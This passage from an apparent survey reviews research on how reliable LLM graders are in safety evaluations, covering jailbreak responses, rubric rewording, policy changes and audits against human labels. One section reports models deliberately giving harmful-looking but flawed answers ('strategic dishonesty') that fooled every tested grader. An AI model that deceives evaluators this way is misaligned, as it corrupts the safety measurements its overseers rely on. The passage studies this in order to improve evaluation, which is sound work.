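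With 16 records per test, all of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of violations caught is 44% to 86% for Opus and 64% to 97% for Gemini. For corrected records, the interval is 72% to 99% for Opus and 51% to 90% for Gemini. The approximate interval for d′ is 0.9 to 3.2 for Opus and 0.8 to 2.9 for Gemini, so either could be a much better detector than the other. Reliably detecting a difference in d′ as small as 0.2 would take roughly 2,000 records of each kind.

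The difference in strictness is only slightly better supported. Gemini flagged a violation in 18 of the 32 records and Opus in 12. If Gemini flagged every record that Opus did, plus six more, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.03. If Opus flagged even one record that Gemini passed, p rises to 0.07.

One strength of this design, which the label-flip test lacks, is that both sets of records went through the same editing process, so a grader that simply reacts to edited text should react to both. The match is imperfect because people revised 14 of the violation records but only two of the corrected ones. A grader might have flagged a record because the style changed where a person had revised it.

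### Claims that go further than their evidence

Chen and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test, with human labels for the edits and neutral edits for comparison. The test concerns scientific overclaiming, so the results bear on safety grading only indirectly. Chen and colleagues say that it covers four domains, but they don't name them, say whether safety is one of them, or give results for each. Their editing prompts all concern scientific sentences with evidence from an article.

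At cut-offs that kept invariance (S) at 0.90 or higher, the seven graders averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. The last column below shows each grader's R minus its flip rate under neutral edits.

| Grader | S | R | R minus neutral flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 |
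| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

All seven graders changed their verdicts more often after content edits than after neutral ones, by 26 percentage points on average. They reacted more clearly than the automatic reviewers of whole papers that Dycke and Gurevych studied, perhaps because a change is easier to notice in a single sentence. But even the best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the changes. Llama 4 Scout missed 91%, yet it would have ranked above Haiku in a test of invariance alone, because it was one of the two steadiest graders under neutral edits.

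The graders are mostly small or inexpensive models, so the largest current models may do better. The ranking is also approximate, because their S values differ.

Sensitivity varied widely with the type of edit. The next table averages over the seven graders.

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | wider | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | wider | 44.5% |
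| Condition removed | stronger | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | wider | 35.8% |
| Larger population | wider | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | stronger | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | stronger | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | none | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | none | 5.3% |
| Layout changed | none | 2.9% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two kinds of overclaim. Graders changed their verdict on 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that stated it more strongly.

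The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval, computed by resampling the original sentences, was 0.052 to 0.189. The gap was about the same (0.125) on the edits that all three annotators had labelled alike, which counts against the idea that it arose only because the strengthened claims were less clear-cut. It had the same sign for all seven graders, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. The researchers had predicted a much larger gap of 0.33 and had said beforehand that they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The observed gap is above that threshold, but its interval includes values below it.

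Sentence length could also explain the gap, because edits that widened a claim usually made the sentence longer and edits that strengthened it usually made it shorter. However, the graders tended to rate longer sentences as slightly better supported. This would make them miss some of the widened claims, so the true gap may be larger than 0.121. The gap also remained both among edits that lengthened the sentence (0.149) and among edits that shortened it (0.073).

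The division of edits into "wider" and "stronger" is less certain. Removing a condition counts as strengthening a claim, yet graders noticed it more often than two of the four widening edits. The paper reports that its division accounts for 40% of the variation between the seven types of edit. Another division, chosen after seeing the data, accounts for 50%, and separates changes to what a claim explicitly covers from changes to words of possibility and degree. Graders may therefore be worst at noticing changes to words such as "may" and "substantially".

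If this weakness carried over to safety grading, a grader might notice a changed number but miss a weakened warning. In the painkiller reply, "take no more than eight tablets" could become "try to take no more than eight tablets", which turns a limit into advice. A grader applying a rubric that requires a firm limit should then change its verdict. The same kind of experiment could test this hypothesis with medical leaflets instead of scientific articles.

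The paper also makes two claims that its data don't support. The abstract says that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of overclaim, but the researchers did not run that experiment. The main text says they tested two common remedies for unreliable grading, combining several graders and taking repeated votes from one, but an appendix lists both tests as not yet run. The paper therefore leaves open whether methods that make verdicts more stable also make graders more sensitive.

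### Verdicts that change in the wrong direction

R ignores the direction of a change. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, recorded the direction as well. They took 500 conversations from HealthBench and one rubric criterion for each. A language model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded the two separately. The results for the 493 usable pairs were:

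| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both wrong, each the reverse of the correct one | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict differed within 274 of the 493 pairs, so R is 0.556, almost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's in the test of overclaiming. But in about a third of those 274 pairs, the grader accepted the response written to violate the criterion and rejected the one written to satisfy it. Overall, it accepted 59% of the responses written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it, which gives a d′ of only about 0.5. R ignores the direction of the difference, so on R alone this grader would look as sensitive as one of the better ones.

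The 186 correct reversals still outnumber the 88 wrong ones by far more than chance would explain, so the grader reacted to content to some extent. The paper's text reports that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6% of pairs, but its counts give 44.4%.

The study provides little evidence about the graders that safety evaluations now use, because its grader, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model several generations old. The researchers write that the problem "is not a model capacity limitation", but they tested no larger grader, so a lack of capacity could well explain the result. They also list a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries and report no repeated gradings, so some of the differences in verdict within pairs, in either direction, may be noise.

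Another problem is that the responses are not minimal edits. Mistral-7B wrote each one from scratch, so the two in a pair can differ in length, tone, fluency and medical content as well as in the property that the criterion describes. A grader could give different verdicts because of any of these differences. Mistral-7B probably also failed to produce the intended contrast in some pairs, since a small model may lack the medical knowledge to satisfy a clinician's criterion. A grader would be right to give both responses in such a pair the same verdict, so if one pair in five had no real contrast, a perfect grader would score at most 80%. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they do not report how many were sound or how well different people agreed.

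Regenerating the full response would be less of a problem if the study had included a neutral comparison, such as pairs of separately written responses that both satisfy the criterion. It has no such pairs, so it does not measure S or a baseline shift.

### Responses that sound harmful but give no usable help

Jailbreaks produce a natural version of the content test, because a jailbroken model may answer in a confident, detailed tone but give wrong or useless information. If the grader is meant to measure usable harmful help, the correct verdict is "safe" even though the response looks harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a harmful answer may also use neutral language, and that a response with toxic language may not answer the request at all.

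Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that many reported jailbreaks produce useless answers. They describe four ways a response can fail even when the model doesn't refuse: it may argue against the request, drift to another subject, contain factual errors, or be incoherent. The attack itself can cause these failures, because many jailbreak methods add irrelevant or garbled text to the prompt, which lowers the quality of the answer.

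In one of the paper's examples, a response to a question about a dangerous procedure gives a precise but badly wrong figure. The older benchmark AdvBench, which searches for refusal phrases, counts the response as a successful jailbreak. Someone can detect the error only by comparing the figure with a reference answer.

The researchers built a grader that checks for these errors in stages. HarmBench's classifier gives the first verdict. If that verdict is "harmful", a language model without the usual safety restrictions reasons through the response and gives a second verdict. The next checks test whether the response is coherent and uses the details in the prompt. Depending on the request, the last stage may run code in an isolated environment, compare technical claims with answers written by experts, or measure how abusive a message is.

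This comes closer to measuring usable help than a single overall verdict, but a response must pass every applicable check to count as harmful. The later stages can therefore remove "harmful" verdicts but can't add one that the first classifier missed. If four checks each independently rejected 5% of the harmful responses by mistake, the grader would miss about 19% of them. When no expert answer exists, the factual check relies on the language model's own knowledge, which may contain the same error as the response.

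A model can also produce useless answers on purpose, which Panfilov and colleagues call strategic dishonesty in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025). They told more than 80 models to respond to harmful requests with answers that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed. After removing the refusals, they scored the remaining answers with eight graders. Six were established graders, including HarmBench's classifier, WildGuard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The other two were GPT-5-mini with the grading prompts from JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

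The fake answers misled all eight graders. More capable models wrote more convincing ones, and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every grader. StrongREJECT's separate ratings of refusal and quality did not solve the problem, even with GPT-5-mini as the grader. Rating how specific and convincing an answer is may not help when a false answer has both qualities.

The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to its known tendency to label few responses harmful. It has a low false-alarm rate and a very high miss rate. Its result reflects a higher threshold for flagging responses and is not evidence that it can tell a fake from a working answer. To show that ability, a grader would have to accept the fakes and still flag genuine answers to the same requests. The main comparison scores only the fakes, so it measures the false-alarm rate but not the hit rate.

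It is also hard to show that the fakes were harmless. A model told to give a flawed answer may give a correct one anyway, as QwQ-32B sometimes did on EvilMath, a set of questions with checkable answers. For the harmful requests, the researchers relied on probes trained to detect deception from a model's internal activations. The probes separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones on EvilMath, and they also classified the harmful-sounding fakes as deceptive. This is reasonable evidence that the model intended to deceive, but a deliberately flawed answer can still contain dangerous information. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which most outside evaluators of commercial models don't have.

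Some researchers would not count the graders' verdicts as errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) told its human annotators to judge compliance and apparent intent rather than technical accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Under that rule, replacing a correct detail with a wrong one should not change the verdict, and a grader that ignores the edit is correct. The rule suits a study of whether a model's refusals hold, but it is less suitable for estimating how much an attacker would gain.

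A finer set of labels could record both whether a model refused and whether its answer works. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates successful answers from unrelated, fragmentary and incorrect ones. With these categories, an edit that makes working instructions useless should change the label from "successful" to "incorrect", and the new label would still show that the model did not refuse.

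Whether an error makes a response safer also depends on the request. Wrong instructions for a weapon may protect the public, but a wrong dose in an answer about a painkiller can harm the reader. A grader that had learned to treat false technical detail as harmless would pass the "eighteen tablets" version of the painkiller reply. Safety evaluations cover both kinds of request, so a test of sensitivity needs edits that introduce both errors that remove harm and errors that create it.

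The fake answers in the test of graders came from models explicitly told to produce them, so they do not show how often models fake answers in ordinary evaluations. In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told models they could refuse, comply or fake an answer, and let them choose. Many chose to fake, but the rate varied widely, even within one model family, and GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. Models may choose differently in practice, because a normal request does not list deception as an option. The researchers do cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that seemed to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, which caused errors in automatic grading.

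Differences in how often models give convincing but useless answers could distort a safety comparison. Suppose two models each give usable help with 10 of 100 harmful requests. The first refuses the other 90, while the second refuses 60 and answers 30 with convincing nonsense. A grader that cannot tell the nonsense from usable help, and marks both as harmful, would report harmful-response rates of 10% for the first model and 40% for the second, although an attacker would get the same amount of usable help from both.

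## Experiments that change the grader's instructions or context

Other experiments keep the responses fixed and change the grader's instructions or background information. This avoids the risk that an edit to a response changes more than the researcher intended. If verdicts differ between versions by more than noise, the responses cannot be the cause. Such a difference is a fault if the researcher only reworded the rubric, but a new definition of harm should change some verdicts.

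### One definition of harm in twelve wordings

Zhang's twelve prompts called for either claim-by-claim grading or one overall assessment, and either addressed the grader as an experienced safety evaluator or plainly described the task. Each of the four combinations had three versions meant to differ only in surface wording. Claude Sonnet 4-6 used every prompt to grade the same stored responses, which six models had given to HarmBench's 400 requests.

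DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied the most, by 24.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points, and the average for the six models was 13.4. Surface wording accounted for much of this variation. Within a single combination, DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 points, and the average for the six models was 10.8. For five of the models, the third version gave the highest rate in all four combinations. Zhang points to the persona in that version, a "seasoned content safety specialist", but rates also rose in the third version of the prompts without a persona, so the persona can't be the whole explanation.

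Most of the variation came from copyright requests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points, and no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it accounts for up to 10 of the about 12 points by which the combined rate for all six models varied. All twelve prompts use specific, actionable information as the standard of harm, and it is hard to say whether a paraphrase of a protected text meets it. The result is much weaker evidence about dangerous instructions, although the 4.3-point variation for chemical and biological requests is large relative to their average rate of 5.5%.

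The ranking of the tested models mostly survived. Zhang measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Six models form 15 pairs, so the mean tau of 0.89 means that two prompts ordered fewer than one pair differently on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful-response rate under all twelve prompts. The order of models with similar rates was less stable. Claude Sonnet 4-6 looked safer than GLM-5 under all six claim-by-claim prompts, but slightly less safe under two of the overall-assessment prompts. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2 as consistently the safest model, but it and GPT-4.1 switched order between prompts in 51.5% of simulated samples.

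These rates do not show which responses the grader labelled harmful under each prompt. A prompt that only made the grader stricter would add "harmful" labels without removing any, and this alone can make kappa low. At DeepSeek V3's lowest and highest rates, 13.3% and 37.5%, kappa would be 0.41 even if every response labelled harmful under the more lenient prompt was also labelled harmful under the stricter one. The mean kappa over all pairs of prompts was 0.62, while a rough calculation from the average rates suggests that differences in strictness alone would have given about 0.76. The choice of prompt therefore seems to have affected, to some extent, which responses were labelled harmful as well as how many. Part of the gap may be noise, which Zhang could have measured by grading the responses twice with the same prompt but did not.

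The results for MiniMax M2 are a clearer sign that the grader changed which responses it flagged. Asking the grader for an overall assessment raised the average rate for the other five models but lowered MiniMax M2's from about 2.8% to 0.4%. A uniform change in strictness would have moved all six in the same direction. However, the drop is only nine or ten responses out of 400.

Zhang also tried other grader models, but gave them different prompts. GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4-6 on the same instructions. GLM-5 used only the third version of each prompt and labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4-6 labelled about 17% harmful with those prompts. The lower rate of 7.9% reported for Claude Sonnet 4-6 comes from a different set of prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with GLM-5's rate.

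None of this shows which prompt is correct, because Zhang had no human labels for the responses.

### Agreement across wordings and on repeated runs

*JudgeSense* supplies the baseline of repeated runs that Zhang's experiment lacks. A grader sees each item under two wordings of the same instruction, and sees each wording twice. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which two runs agree, and the main measure is

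ΔJSS = JSS across two wordings − JSS on repeated runs.

A negative ΔJSS means that a grader's ratings agree less often when the instruction is reworded than when the same instruction is repeated. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating on 99.8% of repeated runs but on 79.2% of items when the wording changed, so its ΔJSS was −0.206.

The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, none about safety. Across 25 graders, the average loss of agreement was 0.181 for coherence, 0.057 for factual accuracy, 0.045 for choosing the better of two answers and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The researchers treated 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Models from one developer tend to share weaknesses, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above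 that threshold. Much of the loss for coherence came from its five-point scale, and merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced that loss to 0.074.

ΔJSS is the excess flip rate with its sign reversed, so noise shrinks it in the same way and can make an unstable grader look stable. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on only 67.0% of repeated runs and agreed across wordings on only 61.6% of items, yet its ΔJSS of −0.054 looks much better than Claude Haiku 4.5's. The researchers therefore do not interpret any result where agreement on repeated runs is below 90%.

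The measure counts any disagreement between wordings as instability, so both wordings must call for the same judgement. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one of its questions reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". A grader that answered both questions correctly would have counted as inconsistent. A program now checks for this kind of error, but no independent rater has confirmed that the 40 pairs of instructions are equivalent.

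*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* required three human annotators to agree that each reworded safety policy kept the same scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other properties. Three of the four small graders still changed 3.5% to 7.6% of their verdicts beyond the noise floor. Restructuring the policy's sentences had the largest effect of any single kind of rewrite, changing 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond noise. Collecting the policy's exceptions at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's.

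GPT-5.6 Sol, the one larger model in the study, showed no excess above its noise floor of 6.3%. The paper still rates it "fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases under equivalent policies. But that figure includes noise, and since there was no excess, most of those changes would probably have occurred even if the policy had stayed the same.

### Background information that should not matter

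The same study added version numbers and notes from a review committee to the safety policy. This changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The highest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini, whose noise floor of 6.8% could account for much of it.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave graders notes about what would happen to the tested model. One note said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be shut down permanently, and a third that models with high safety scores would reach millions of users. Three graders scored the same 1,520 responses with and without each note. The largest change on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which labelled 33.1% of borderline responses "unsafe" without a note and 23.3% with the note about millions of users.

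Gupta and colleagues conclude that such notes consistently make graders more lenient, by 2.2 to 3.5 points on average. Their full tables support a weaker claim, since the averages calculated from them range from 0.3 to 2.6 points. The share of "unsafe" labels fell in 46 of the 72 results on the safety benchmarks and rose in 16, and 13 of those rises were on one benchmark, WildGuard. The researchers did not measure a noise floor, although they ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0.6. The notes may well have had some effect, but the largest of 72 noisy results probably exaggerates it.

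*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of graders that inspect agents' work, used an irrelevant note as a control. A note of the same length with a named source but no claim had about the same effect. Telling the grader in a note that a fault was present changed verdicts far more than asking it to check for one. The graders were therefore responding much more to the claim than to the extra text.

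### Explanations of unfamiliar terms

Some background information should change a verdict. A grader that does not know a new slang word may misjudge a request that contains it, and an explanation of the word should help. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this on ten general-purpose models and three safety classifiers. In most of their experiments, the graded text was a user's request, not a model's response. They define two measures:

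context-sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ + cᵢ | s) ≠ g(xᵢ | s)]

steerability = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ | s′) ≠ g(xᵢ | s)]

Here g(x | s) is the verdict on text x under safety definition s, c is an explanation of something in the text, and s′ is a different definition. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match, so both measures are flip rates.

To test unfamiliar terms, the researchers used 194 English requests with slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of many graders' training data. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe requests that the grader catches. Explaining the terms raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS-20B, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explaining regional terms in 779 French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean requests did not consistently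 help, probably because the graders could already interpret most of them.

Alloula and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched the requests, to test whether any extra text would have had the same effect. Average F1 hardly changed, so the earlier gain came from the information in the explanations. But F1 can stay the same while individual verdicts change, if corrections and new errors cancel out. The graders that changed the most verdicts after relevant explanations also tended to do so after irrelevant ones. Some of the graders' measured context-sensitivity is therefore a general reaction to added text. The researchers could have removed this part by subtracting the flip rate for irrelevant explanations.

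Low context-sensitivity can also be correct. One request asked why people online kept writing "learn Chinese". The explanation was that sports fans use the phrase to mock players who might end up in a Chinese league. No grader changed its verdict, which was probably right because the request seems harmless with either meaning.

### New definitions and arbitrary labels

To measure steerability, Alloula and colleagues started with a definition of unsafe content that covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate, but mostly allowed neutral information about them. One variant treated every mention of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. A stricter variant counted any mention of the five categories as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm.

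On the multilingual requests, the graders changed 5% of their verdicts on average under the new definitions, when more than 15% should have changed. Removing the original definition had almost no effect on accuracy. These results suggest that the graders relied largely on their own standard of safety, which was close to the original definition.

The difference between 5% and 15% probably overstates the problem. Under the original definition, the graders' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe requests) was only 67%. A grader that had already wrongly labelled a neutral request "unsafe" would not have needed to change its verdict when the stricter definition made that label correct.

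A deliberately absurd definition, which made only mentions of ball sports unsafe, gave more direct evidence. Most graders scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and school subjects, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. The researchers then applied the rule to the multilingual requests, which were all safe under it because none mentioned a ball sport. The two Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, still got 15% to 45% of the verdicts wrong. These graders sometimes applied the usual idea of harm instead of a simple, explicit instruction.

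The researchers next removed all mention of safety and asked the graders to sort requests into categories 1 and 2. Flip rates under the new definitions more than doubled, and balanced accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the graders applied the stricter definition to multilingual responses, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing, even though the verdicts were more steerable.

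Alloula and colleagues conclude that the association with safety makes graders rigid. This is plausible, but the prompt with numbered categories also explained the rules differently. The original prompt described low and high severity and then defined high severity as unsafe, while the numbered prompt stated, topic by topic, which content belonged in which category. Clearer rules could have made the graders easier to steer even with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Accuracy under the original definition was similar with both prompts, but graders were just as accurate when given no definition, so that comparison does not rule out an effect of clarity.

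*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that changing the standard had a much larger effect. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts on agents' records. The lenient policy relaxed the threshold for every kind of risk, while Alloula and colleagues' variants often contradicted common rules about particular topics. It may be easier to make a grader more lenient overall than to make it treat self-harm as safe and sexual health as unsafe.

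The larger reactions may not have been the right size. Half of the records in that study's main sample had different human labels under strict and lenient standards. If the same was true of the 200 records used for this test, about half of the verdicts should have changed, so Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few (32%) and DeepSeek V3.2 too many (70.5%). The paper also claims that graders react to real and meaningless policy changes with "comparable strength", but its own results contradict this. No rewrite that kept the policy's meaning changed more than about 10% of any grader's verdicts beyond noise.

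### When a changed verdict is a fault

A flip rate needs to be read against the correct verdicts for each version of the instructions.

| Change to the grader's prompt | Correct verdict | What a valid grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Same rubric in other words | unchanged | keeps its verdict |
| Note about consequences for the tested model | unchanged | keeps its verdict |
| Explanation of an unfamiliar term | unchanged | changes its verdict only if it was wrong |
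| New definition of harm | changes for some responses | changes exactly those verdicts |

Suppose two graders judge 100 responses correctly, and then a new definition changes the correct verdict on 15 of them. One grader changes its verdict on those 15, and the other changes its verdict on 15 others. Both have a steerability of 0.15, but the first is now right about all 100 responses and the second about only 70. The average harmful-response rate could also be the same for both.

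One can reasonably prefer a grader that applies its own stable standard. If two companies write different rubrics and a grader follows each exactly, the companies' harmful-response rates will not be comparable. A company could also improve its results by narrowing its definition of harm. Alloula and colleagues, who generally favour adaptable graders, warn that such graders are more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information.

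*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that grade whether answers are correct, offers some evidence of stability. Strict or lenient personas lowered some weaker graders' accuracy by 10% to 12%, while results for Qwen3-14B varied by only 0.08% across six personas. *SLMJury* interprets this as evidence that well-trained models have a stable internal criterion. However, whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how lenient the grader is told to be, whereas safety policies can legitimately differ, so a safety grader is not always right to ignore a request for leniency.

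The case for steerability is stronger when an evaluation has a particular purpose. A news organisation may need descriptions of violence that a general chatbot should avoid, and a request about alcohol may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Evaluators also use the rubric to define what they are measuring. The content-only rubric that helped GPT-4o-mini disregard token refusals worked only because the grader followed it. If a grader substitutes its own standard, the published rubric no longer describes what the score measures. Even if each grader's standard is stable, two graders may have different standards, so their results may not be comparable.

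These aims conflict less if the grader gives different weight to different sources. It should follow the evaluator's rubric but ignore any redefinition of harm in the response. *Grounded but Not Immune* found that graders tended to give more weight to their instructions than to a line inside the record they were inspecting. This protects against manipulation through the response, but not against a misleading note placed among the instructions.

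Even a rubric that the evaluator controls can be hard to apply consistently when it has many rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), graders judged the same scenario against a rule shown alone and within a full set of rules. With the full set, verdicts changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model, and graders almost always found fewer violations. Some of this leniency may be correct, because one rule can create an exception to another. Leniency is harder to defend when the affected rule is meant to override the others, as happened with three of the 20 highest-level rules in OpenAI's specification for its models' behaviour.

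## Audits against human labels

Editing a response or a prompt can show what changes a grader's verdict, but not how often the grader is wrong about the responses an evaluation collects. An audit measures this by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on existing responses. These include partial help, half-hearted refusals and garbled text that a researcher might not think to write. But each response combines several features, so an audit can't isolate which one caused an error. If a grader wrongly flags a long, blunt reply from a small model, the cause could be the length, the tone, the poor writing or the request.

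### Human labels for attack responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random and collected answers from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models received plain requests and requests altered by four attacks. Two attacks optimised text added to the request, one of them using a grader's feedback. The third used a second model to rewrite the request, and the fourth collected many answers to slightly altered versions of it. People then rated answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

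The paper uses 6,642 human labels, as its abstract states, though its introduction gives the number as 6,442 at one point. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses and hired annotators to label another 4,272, and the totals by verdict (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless) also add up to 6,642. These totals make 22% of the responses harmful and 78% harmless, but the paper swaps the two percentages. The researchers checked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

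The paper describes three ways in which responses in a jailbreak test can differ from those on which a grader was validated. Under attack shift, the attack distorts the text of the answer. Under model shift, the answers come from a model that writes differently. Under data shift, the subject is harder to judge, such as subtle propaganda rather than explicit violence. Four safety classifiers, including HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3, graded a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper reports their average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

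The shifts also interacted. HarmBench's classifier correctly graded only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, but 58% of the larger Gemma model's. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, also found that graders' agreement with people depends on the tested model. Agreement was especially low when GPT-4.1-mini graded answers from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

The main problem was poor discrimination between harmful and harmless responses, so a stricter or more lenient threshold would not have helped much. The researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5. For JailJudge, another of the four classifiers, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, 0.64 corresponds to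 a d′ of about 0.5.

### How the choice of responses affects accuracy

These figures cover only responses that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labelling everything would have cost the researchers too much. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and left harmful responses together with harmless ones that the grader had wrongly flagged. The figures therefore do not describe a classifier's accuracy on ordinary output.

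Such a filter can greatly change a grader's measured accuracy. Suppose a model gives 850 plain refusals, 100 harmful answers and 50 harmless answers that look harmful. A grader that recognises refusals but flags everything else is right about 950 of the 1,000 responses, or 95%. On the 150 that pass the filter, its accuracy is 67%. If the researcher then balances the harmful and harmless answers, its accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than chance.

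Real results fit this explanation. Eiras and colleagues' study had no such filter, and HarmBench's classifier had an accuracy of 83% on its 100 unedited responses. In *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of models on financial requests, Qwen3-32B matched the majority of three annotators with finance training on about 93.6% of responses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic graders disagreed. After discussion, they still considered 108 ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases (78%). These audits used different graders and definitions of harm, so the filter is probably not the only reason for the gap.

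High detection rates need the same scrutiny. In *FinSafetyBench*, the grader had flagged about half of the audited responses as successful attacks. It caught 91.5% of the actual successes and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the failures, so about 9% of the unflagged responses were successes. If a full evaluation flags only 10% of responses, and the error rates within the flagged and unflagged groups stay the same, the true success rate is nearly 18% and the grader catches only 54% of successes. The paper's conclusion that automatic grading may "slightly underestimate" success holds only if the grader flags a large share of responses.

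### Corrected attack success rates

Evaluators often count an attack as successful on a request if a grader flags any of the answers. The attack that draws many answers made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a very low false-alarm rate would give it many apparent successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this with

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision,

where precision is the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. Suppose one attack has a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 0.2, and another has 40% and 0.6. Their corrected rates are 18% and 24%, so the weaker attack becomes the stronger one. The paper's main example has a similar reversal. The many-answers attack had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared and the lowest corrected one.

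This correction is rough because precision is measured per response, while the success rate is measured per request. With a precision of 0.2, ten flagged answers to one request would include at least one harmful answer 89% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably are not, since a request that misleads a grader once may do so again. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before calling an attack successful. Their correction also does not account for harmful answers that the screening grader missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged answers.

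When attacks optimised a request over many steps, people did not rate the answers from later steps as more harmful than those from earlier ones. This suggests that optimisation mainly overcomes refusal. But the filter had already removed most refusals, including those from early steps, so it would have hidden much of any increase in rated harm.

The researchers also built a more reliable benchmark by keeping only the 41 requests on which the classifiers were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Dropping requests that are hard to grade may also remove subtler kinds of harm from the benchmark.

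### A classifier that flags nearly everything

An audit that includes only harmful responses cannot distinguish a good detector from one that flags everything. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven safety classifiers on Chinese questions and answers. They wrote 538 risky queries, disguised them in 21 ways to make 8,877 more, and collected answers from four large open models. About 20% of the responses were unsafe. The table gives results for five of the classifiers on the disguised queries, with the last three columns calculated from the reported rates.

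| Classifier | Unsafe caught | Safe flagged | d′ | c | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −0.66 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 1.22 | 0.78 | 15% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 1.13 | 1.30 | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 1.37 | 0.80 | 15% |
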